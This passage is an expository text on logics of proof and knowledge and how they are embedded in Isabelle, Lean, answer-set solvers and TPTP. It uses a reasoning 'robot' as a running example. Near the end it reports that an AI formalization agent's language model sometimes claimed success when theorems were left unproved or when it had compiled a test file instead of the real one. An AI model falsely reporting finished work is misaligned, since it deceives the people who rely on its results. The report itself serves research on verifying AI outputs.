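In 1933 Gödel suggested reading provability as a modal operator and connected it with the logic S4. But S4 contains □φ → φ, which isn't a law of provability in Peano arithmetic. In the 1990s Sergei Artemov kept this principle by naming individual proofs. In his logic of proofs, t:φ means "t is a proof of φ", and t:φ → φ is an axiom.

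The agent can prove t:φ → φ for each particular t despite Löb's theorem, because it can check whether t is a proof of φ. If it is, the agent can prove φ. If it isn't, the agent can prove that t:φ is false. The conditional follows in either case. By contrast, □φ means only that some proof of φ exists, so the agent has no particular proof to check.

The logic builds names for complex proofs from names for simpler ones:

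| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s:(φ → ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ) | Applying s to t gives a proof by modus ponens. |
| t:φ → !t:(t:φ) | Checking t gives a proof that t is a proof of φ. |
| s:φ → (s + t):φ and t:φ → (s + t):φ | Combining two proofs keeps what each one proves. |
| t:φ → φ | What t proves is true. |

Artemov showed that every theorem of S4 becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs if we replace its boxes with suitable names of proofs. For example, □p → □□p becomes x:p → !x:(x:p). So in arithmetic, the box of S4 can stand for particular proofs that we could name, rather than for the existence of a proof.

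Justification logic extends the idea from mathematical proofs to other reasons for belief, such as observations or testimony. When those reasons may mislead, logicians can drop the axiom t:φ → φ. They can also describe how an agent reached a conclusion, which the operator B leaves out. Suppose our original robot has the premises p, p → q and q → r for reasons a, b and c respectively. Then b·a is its reason for q, and c·(b·a) is its reason for r. Each dot corresponds to one use of modus ponens, so the term for a reason built up over a thousand steps could be very long.

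This expresses claim 2, that the robot can derive r, well, because the formula (c·(b·a)):r includes the derivation. Claim 4, that the robot never derives u, is harder to express, since it means that no t is a derivation of u. The basic logic of proofs can't express this because it has no quantifiers over proofs. If we add such quantifiers, we can define □φ as "there is a t such that t:φ", and Löb's theorem applies again.

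## How are these logics run in existing theorem provers?

Some modal logics have automatic provers, but most users encode a logic of reasoning in a general-purpose prover such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean. The prover's own logic serves as the metalanguage. In a shallow embedding, the user translates each sentence into a statement of its meaning in the prover's logic, so a claim about what an agent knows becomes an ordinary claim about possible worlds. In a deep embedding, the user defines the logic's sentences and proofs as data, which is a form of quotation. Shallow embeddings usually get more help from automatic provers, but a deep embedding can describe the robot, which a shallow embedding based on possible worlds can't do.

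### Sentences as functions on worlds

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for classical higher-order logic. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, defines a basic modal logic in it with a few lines. Each modal sentence is a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Let R be the accessibility relation, and read "λw." as "the function that takes w to". Then:

- ¬φ is λw. ¬(φ w)
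- φ → ψ is λw. (φ w → ψ w)
- □φ is λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v)

The connectives and the quantifier on the right-hand side of each definition are Isabelle's own. A modal sentence is valid if its function returns true at every world. When Isabelle unfolds these definitions, □p at the world w becomes ∀v (R w v → p v), which is Moore's translation of "the agent knows p". The definitions add no axioms, so they can't make Isabelle's logic inconsistent.

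Isabelle's existing tools then work on the unfolded formulas. Sledgehammer sends a goal to external automatic provers, and Nitpick searches for a small model in which the goal is false. Benzmüller used Nitpick to check whether axiom 4 follows if every world is accessible from itself, and it found a counterexample with three worlds.

Benzmüller also tested the main axiom of provability logic, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. The tools proved that the axiom holds if the accessibility relation is transitive and has no endless chains of worlds. They also proved that the axiom rules out endless chains, but they didn't find a proof that it implies transitivity.

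This approach benefits when general higher-order provers improve. Vampire 5.0 solved 449 of the 500 problems in the higher-order theorem division of the July 2025 competition for automatic provers, according to *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026).

The drawback is that sentences with the same truth value at every world are the same function. This includes p and ¬¬p, so anything we say about the robot that applies to one also applies to the other. This is a milder form of the collapse in Lean, where any two equivalent propositions are equal. If we put a box in front of each of the robot's six premises, Isabelle can prove □u, and the embedding gives the wrong answer on claim 4.

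### The wise men puzzle, solved automatically

The wise men are perfect reasoners, so a shallow embedding suits them. Benzmüller and Reiche (2021), in *Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge*, embedded a logic in which announcements remove worlds. Their sentences take two arguments, the set W of worlds that remain and a world w. If r is an agent's accessibility relation, the two main definitions are:

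- Kφ is λW w. ∀v ((W v ∧ r w v) → φ W v)
- [φ!]ψ is λW w. (φ W w → ψ (λz. W z ∧ φ W z) w)

The agent knows φ if φ is true at every accessible world that remains. The second definition means that if φ is true at w, then ψ is true at w after we remove the worlds where φ is false.

Higher-order logic has variables that can range over relations, so it can also define the worlds reachable in any number of steps, which common knowledge requires. A world v is reachable from w if every transitive relation that includes all the agents' accessibility relations links w to v.

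Benzmüller and Reiche first considered calling a sentence valid if it was true at every world before any announcement. Nitpick found a two-world model in which such a sentence became false after an announcement, which broke a standard rule of the logic. They therefore required a valid sentence to be true for every set W of remaining worlds.

Their version of the puzzle has four men, whom the king questions in turn. They assume it is common knowledge that at least one spot is white, and that if a man's spot isn't white, each of the others knows this. If p₁ means that man 1's spot is white, and so on, the theorem is:

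[¬K₁p₁!][¬K₂p₂!][¬K₃p₃!]K₄p₄

An automatic solver called from Isabelle proved, without human guidance, that the fourth man knows his spot is white after each of the first three says he doesn't know that his own is. For a variant in which the men say they don't know their colour either way, an outside prover found a proof, but Isabelle ran out of time while rebuilding it. Isabelle accepts an outside proof only if it can rebuild it from its own rules.

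The theorem takes the three "no" answers as given and doesn't show that the men were unable to work out their colours, which is the part McCarthy found difficult in modal logic. The tools also failed to prove two of the standard principles of common knowledge, which seem to need induction. Benzmüller and Reiche point out that a user can add these as axioms and prove them later.

### The robot in Lean

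For a deep embedding of the robot, we define its sentences as a data type and list the ways in which a sentence can enter its stock:

```lean
inductive Form where
  | p | q | r | s | t | u | v
  | neg (A : Form)
  | disj (A B : Form)
  | imp (A B : Form)

open Form

def premises : List Form :=
  [p, imp p q, imp q r, disj s t, imp s u, imp t u]

inductive Has : Nat → Form → Prop where
  | start {A} : A ∈ premises → Has 0 A
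  | keep {n A} : Has n A → Has (n + 1) A
  | mp {n A B} : Has n A → Has n (imp A B) → Has (n + 1) B

def Derives (A : Form) : Prop := ∃ n, Has n A
```

Has n A means that the robot has derived A by step n, counting its premises as derived at step 0. The robot starts with its premises, keeps whatever it has, and applies modus ponens. The first four test claims are now short Lean propositions:

| Claim | In Lean |
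|---|---|
| 1. The robot holds p as a premise. | p ∈ premises |
| 2. The robot can derive r. | Derives r |
| 3. The robot has r by step 2 but not by step 1. | Has 2 r ∧ ¬ Has 1 r |
| 4. The robot never derives u. | ¬ Derives u |

We prove claim 2 by building a derivation. The constructor mp gives Has 1 q from the premises p and imp p q. The constructor keep gives Has 1 (imp q r), and a second use of mp gives Has 2 r. For the second half of claim 3, we rule out the two constructors that could have produced Has 1 r. Using keep would need r as a premise, and using mp would need q as a premise, but neither is one.

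Claim 4 again needs induction. Let stock be the list of the six premises together with q and r. We prove that if Has n A, then A is in stock, by considering the last constructor used in the derivation:

1. **start.** A is a premise, and all the premises are in stock.
2. **keep.** The robot already had A one step earlier, so A is in stock by the induction hypothesis.
3. **mp.** The robot had some B and imp B A one step earlier, so both are in stock by the induction hypothesis. As in the first-order proof, imp B A can then only be imp p q or imp q r, so A is q or r, which is in stock.

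Since u is not in stock, the robot never derives it.

In the first-order version, the observer needed an induction schema and axioms stating that different names stand for different formulas and that the list of premises is complete. In Lean, the definitions of Form and Has provide induction and make the formulas distinct, and the definition of premises fixes the list. Belief functions don't collapse either, because p and u are distinct values of the type Form rather than propositions.

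To state claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true, we define the truth of a Form by recursion, given which letters are true. We can then prove by the same kind of induction that everything the robot derives is true if its premises are. For claim 6, the robot assumes v when it does not derive the negation of v, which we write as ¬ Derives (neg v).

A user could also write the robot's single step as a program and let Lean calculate the stock after step 1 or step 2. That is enough for claim 3 but not claim 4.

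### Which connectives to make primitive

We could take the type of sentences from a library. *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) presents such a type for Lean, as part of the computer science library CSLib. The type has constructors for atoms, falsehood, "not", "or" and modal operators, and Girlando and Montesi define φ → ψ as ¬φ ∨ ψ. If we used this type for the robot, we would have the problem that Pucella warned about, because p → q and ¬p ∨ q would be the same sentence.

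Benzmüller's deep embedding makes "not" and "if" primitive instead, and defines φ ∨ ψ as ¬φ → ψ. The robot's premise s ∨ t would then be the conditional ¬s → t. A robot with that premise would conclude that the key was in the drawer if someone told it that the key was not on the desk, which our robot can't do. Neither definition changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, so both are harmless for studying truth. But a description of a reasoner with a particular rule needs a separate constructor for each connective.

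Girlando and Montesi's library defines when a sentence is true at a world, rather than how to derive it, and proves which axioms correspond to which conditions on accessibility. It covers the standard family of fifteen modal logics, including S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Earlier formalizations often repeated the same definitions for each logic. Girlando and Montesi used shared definitions instead, which reduced CSLib's separate code for one logic of computing processes by 67%.

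### How much automation survives

Users can still automate some proofs when they treat sentences as data. Girlando and Montesi give Lean's automatic tactic, grind, rules about the connectives so that it can prove simple modal steps. They leave the definitions of the modal operators out of the default set because those definitions introduce accessible worlds and can make the search much larger. Users add them when a proof needs them.

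Benzmüller compared three embeddings of the same logic on 38 valid statements and 5 invalid ones. In the minimal shallow embedding, a sentence takes only a world as an argument, as in the definitions above. In the maximal one, it also takes the set of worlds, the accessibility relation and the truth values of the atoms.

| Embedding | Valid statements proved | Invalid statements refuted |
|---|---|---|
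| Minimal shallow | 36 of 38 | 5 of 5 |
| Maximal shallow | 34 of 38 | 4 of 5 |
| Deep | 33 of 38 | 5 of 5 |

The differences are small, and Benzmüller warns that such simple examples can't settle the matter. But in the deep embedding, the tools found no proofs for the statements about Löb's axiom. All 38 statements are about modal truth, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the tools handle claims like claim 4, which the shallow embeddings can't express.

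A user can work with several embeddings in one file. Benzmüller defines a function that maps each sentence of the deep embedding to its counterpart in the shallow one, and Isabelle proves automatically, by induction on the deep sentence, that the two are true in the same cases. The user can then prove a modal theorem in the shallow embedding and transfer it to the deep one.

A proof by induction on the structure of the logic's sentences has to start from the deep embedding. The shallow embedding represents each sentence as a function on worlds, which doesn't record how the sentence was built from smaller ones.

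Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extend the method to sentences with quantifiers, such as "the agent knows of every door that it is locked". For the deep version, they had to define substitution, including how to rename variables to avoid clashes. Their logic has only as many variables as there are whole numbers, so a single assignment of things to variables can't cover an uncountable domain. They solved this by proving in Isabelle that every model of their logic contains a countable part in which the same sentences are true.

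### A shared notation for automatic provers

Until recently, provers for modal logics each had their own input format. TPTP, a standard collection of problems and formats for automatic provers, has supported non-classical logics since version 9.0.0. Steen and Sutcliffe (2025), in *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics*, describe the new language. An example in *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (2022) says that Alice knows that pigs don't fly:

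```
{$knows(#alice)} @ (~ pigs_fly)
```

The language also has a connective for "believes". Both connectives are alternative spellings of the box and have no meaning of their own. The user has to specify the axioms for each operator, whether all worlds contain the same things, and whether names refer to the same thing in every world.

These choices can determine whether a conjecture is provable. Steen and Sutcliffe give one that is provable if all worlds contain the same things and whatever is necessary is true, but not if we drop either assumption.

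Version 9.1.0 of the library contains 215 of these problems, of which 154 are theorems, 45 have conjectures that don't follow, and 16 have unknown status. Each uses only one modality, so none is a puzzle about several agents who know different things. Four provers for modal logic accept the problems directly or through a translator. A separate tool turns them into shallow embeddings, which any suitable classical prover can attempt. The tool also handles public announcements.

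The TPTP language can express formulas in logics that no prover yet supports. One of Steen and Sutcliffe's examples uses a connective "usually" to say that birds usually fly. But TPTP has so far standardized only modal logics and a logic of time, so it doesn't define what follows from "usually".

### Default reasoning with answer-set solvers

Default rules have their own solvers. Answer-set programming, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz developed from the late 1980s, uses rules much like Reiter's. Solvers such as clingo search for answer sets, which must pass the same kind of guess-and-check test as Reiter's extensions.

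The robot, including its assumption about the corridor, takes only a few lines. The symbol ":-" means "if", capital letters are variables, and "not" means that the solver can't derive what follows it:

```
has(p).         has(imp(p,q)).  has(imp(q,r)).
has(or(s,t)).   has(imp(s,u)).  has(imp(t,u)).
has(B) :- has(A), has(imp(A,B)).
has(v) :- not has(neg(v)).
```

This program has one answer set, which contains the robot's eight sentences and v. If we add the fact has(neg(v)), the answer set contains neg(v) instead of v. The program is a deep embedding, since p and imp(p,q) are names of sentences, and the robot's only inference rule is modus ponens. The answer set therefore still contains v, as it should, when we add the premises s → ¬v and t → ¬v. If we add the premise v → ¬v instead, the program has no answer set, as we found when we weakened Reiter's test.

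An answer set contains nothing that the rules don't support, so we can read claim 4 from the absence of has(u). The solver supplies the closure principle that a first-order observer has to state. But it needs a complete list of premises. It also replaces the variables with particular terms before solving, which may never end if the agent can derive infinitely many sentences.

Deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete when the rules have no variables and no "or" in their conclusions. On the usual complexity assumptions, this is easier than deciding whether a Reiter extension exists, because the solver doesn't have to work out everything that follows in classical logic.

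### Machine-checked provability logic

For a long time, machine-checked work on provability logic treated it only as a modal logic. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022), for example, shows in the proof assistant HOL Light that a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when it is true in every finite model in which accessibility is transitive and no world is accessible from itself. Unlike this result, Solovay's theorem connects the box with proofs in arithmetic, so a formal proof of the theorem has to define arithmetic's sentences, proofs and provability predicate.

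Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report proving both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in Lean by September 2024 and Solovay's theorem by April 2025. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem, and no earlier one of both incompleteness theorems carried out entirely within arithmetic. Lawrence Paulson's earlier proof of the second incompleteness theorem used a theory of finite sets instead.

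The second theorem is hard to formalize because arithmetic itself has to prove facts about proofs in arithmetic. If a user wrote out those proofs symbol by symbol, Lean would have to check a formal system that describes another formal system. Saitou and Noguchi make the work manageable in two ways:

- They first prove the theorems for any predicate that satisfies conditions like Löb's three, in a theory where the diagonal lemma holds. These proofs are short. They then show that the standard provability predicate satisfies the conditions.
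- To show that arithmetic proves a sentence, they usually show that the sentence is true in every model of the theory. By the completeness of first-order logic, a proof must then exist. Inside a model, they can use Lean's ordinary reasoning.

In 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalized several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda, a proof assistant and programming language related to Lean and Rocq. They defined the types and programs of a small language as data, then interpreted each of its programs in Agda, which shows that the language is consistent if Agda is.

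In a language where propositions are types and proofs are programs, □φ → φ is the type of an interpreter that takes the code of a program of type φ and returns a value of type φ. If the language had such an interpreter for every type, Löb's theorem would give a proof of every proposition. A consistent language in which the theorem holds therefore can't fully interpret itself.

A theorem prover can use a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" when "provable" refers to a weaker system than its own. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this in the proof assistant HOL4 in 2015. They add to HOL4's logic the assumption that a very large infinite set exists, and use it to construct a model of the original logic. For a given φ, their program then produces a proof that φ is true in the model exactly when φ holds outside it. Everything provable in the original logic is true in the model,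 so if φ is provable there, φ holds.

Because of Löb's theorem, the principle covers only the logic without the extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar also describe an extension that uses an infinite sequence of such assumptions and is meant for verifying systems that can replace themselves.

### How far AI systems write these formalizations

Saitou and Noguchi completed their proofs of the three main theorems without AI-generated code, but some of their other proofs in modal and provability logic use AI assistance. By late 2026, AI agents were also writing whole developments of this kind.

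*Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (Xie, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combines a language model with Rocq. One case study is a deep embedding of propositional logic, which defines formulas, derivability and truth, and proves the rules sound and complete. The whole development, which also covers set theory and the real numbers, has 24,379 lines of Rocq.

In early experiments, the language model sometimes reported success when it had left theorems unproved or had compiled a test file instead of the real one. Xie and colleagues now have a separate program check that the right file compiles and that each requested theorem has a finished proof. Their check for proof tasks doesn't reject a new axiom elsewhere in the file, so someone still has to check which axioms the proof uses.

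A proof assistant also can't check whether a definition describes the intended agent. If an AI system formalized the robot with s ∨ t as an abbreviation for ¬s → t, Lean would accept the definitions and a correct proof of claim 4, but the definitions would describe a different robot.

Choosing the wrong semantics for an operator is a similar mistake. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) tests whether language models can avoid it. The two questions in each pair share a formula but differ in one stated rule, such as a condition on accessibility or on what exists in each world. A language model has to judge both correctly, and the right answers come from automatic provers.

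### Logics for specifying AI agents

Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, propose specifying the behaviour of AI agents in formal logics, and match kinds of specification to kinds of logic. They record each run as a log of events, such as calls to software tools, and interpret the formulas over these logs. They also mark which specifications already appear in research on agent reliability and which are their own speculation. Their examples include:

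| Specification | Logic | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's inputs and outputs meet stated conditions. | first-order logic | in use |
| The agent authenticates a customer before retrieving the customer's order. | temporal logic | in use |
| The agent drops a belief once it has seen evidence against it. | dynamic epistemic logic | speculative |
| Cooperating agents have mutual knowledge of a shared plan. | epistemic logic for several agents | speculative |

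The last specification is meant to prevent failures when a planning agent hands work to an agent that carries it out. Barke and Murali require each agent to know the plan and to know that the other knows it. If P states the plan, the requirement is K₁P ∧ K₂P ∧ K₁K₂P ∧ K₂K₁P. The nesting stops at two levels, so this is weaker than common knowledge.

They choose logics mainly for the tools that come with them, since a requirement can be conveyed in English. A shallow embedding of K would let existing provers check what follows from such a specification. But with the possible-worlds meaning of K, an agent knows the plan whenever the plan follows from its information. The specification would count as satisfied even if the second agent had all the necessary messages and never put them together, just as the robot never derives u. To detect this failure, the specification has to state what the second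 agent has derived by the handoff, as claim 3 does for the robot.
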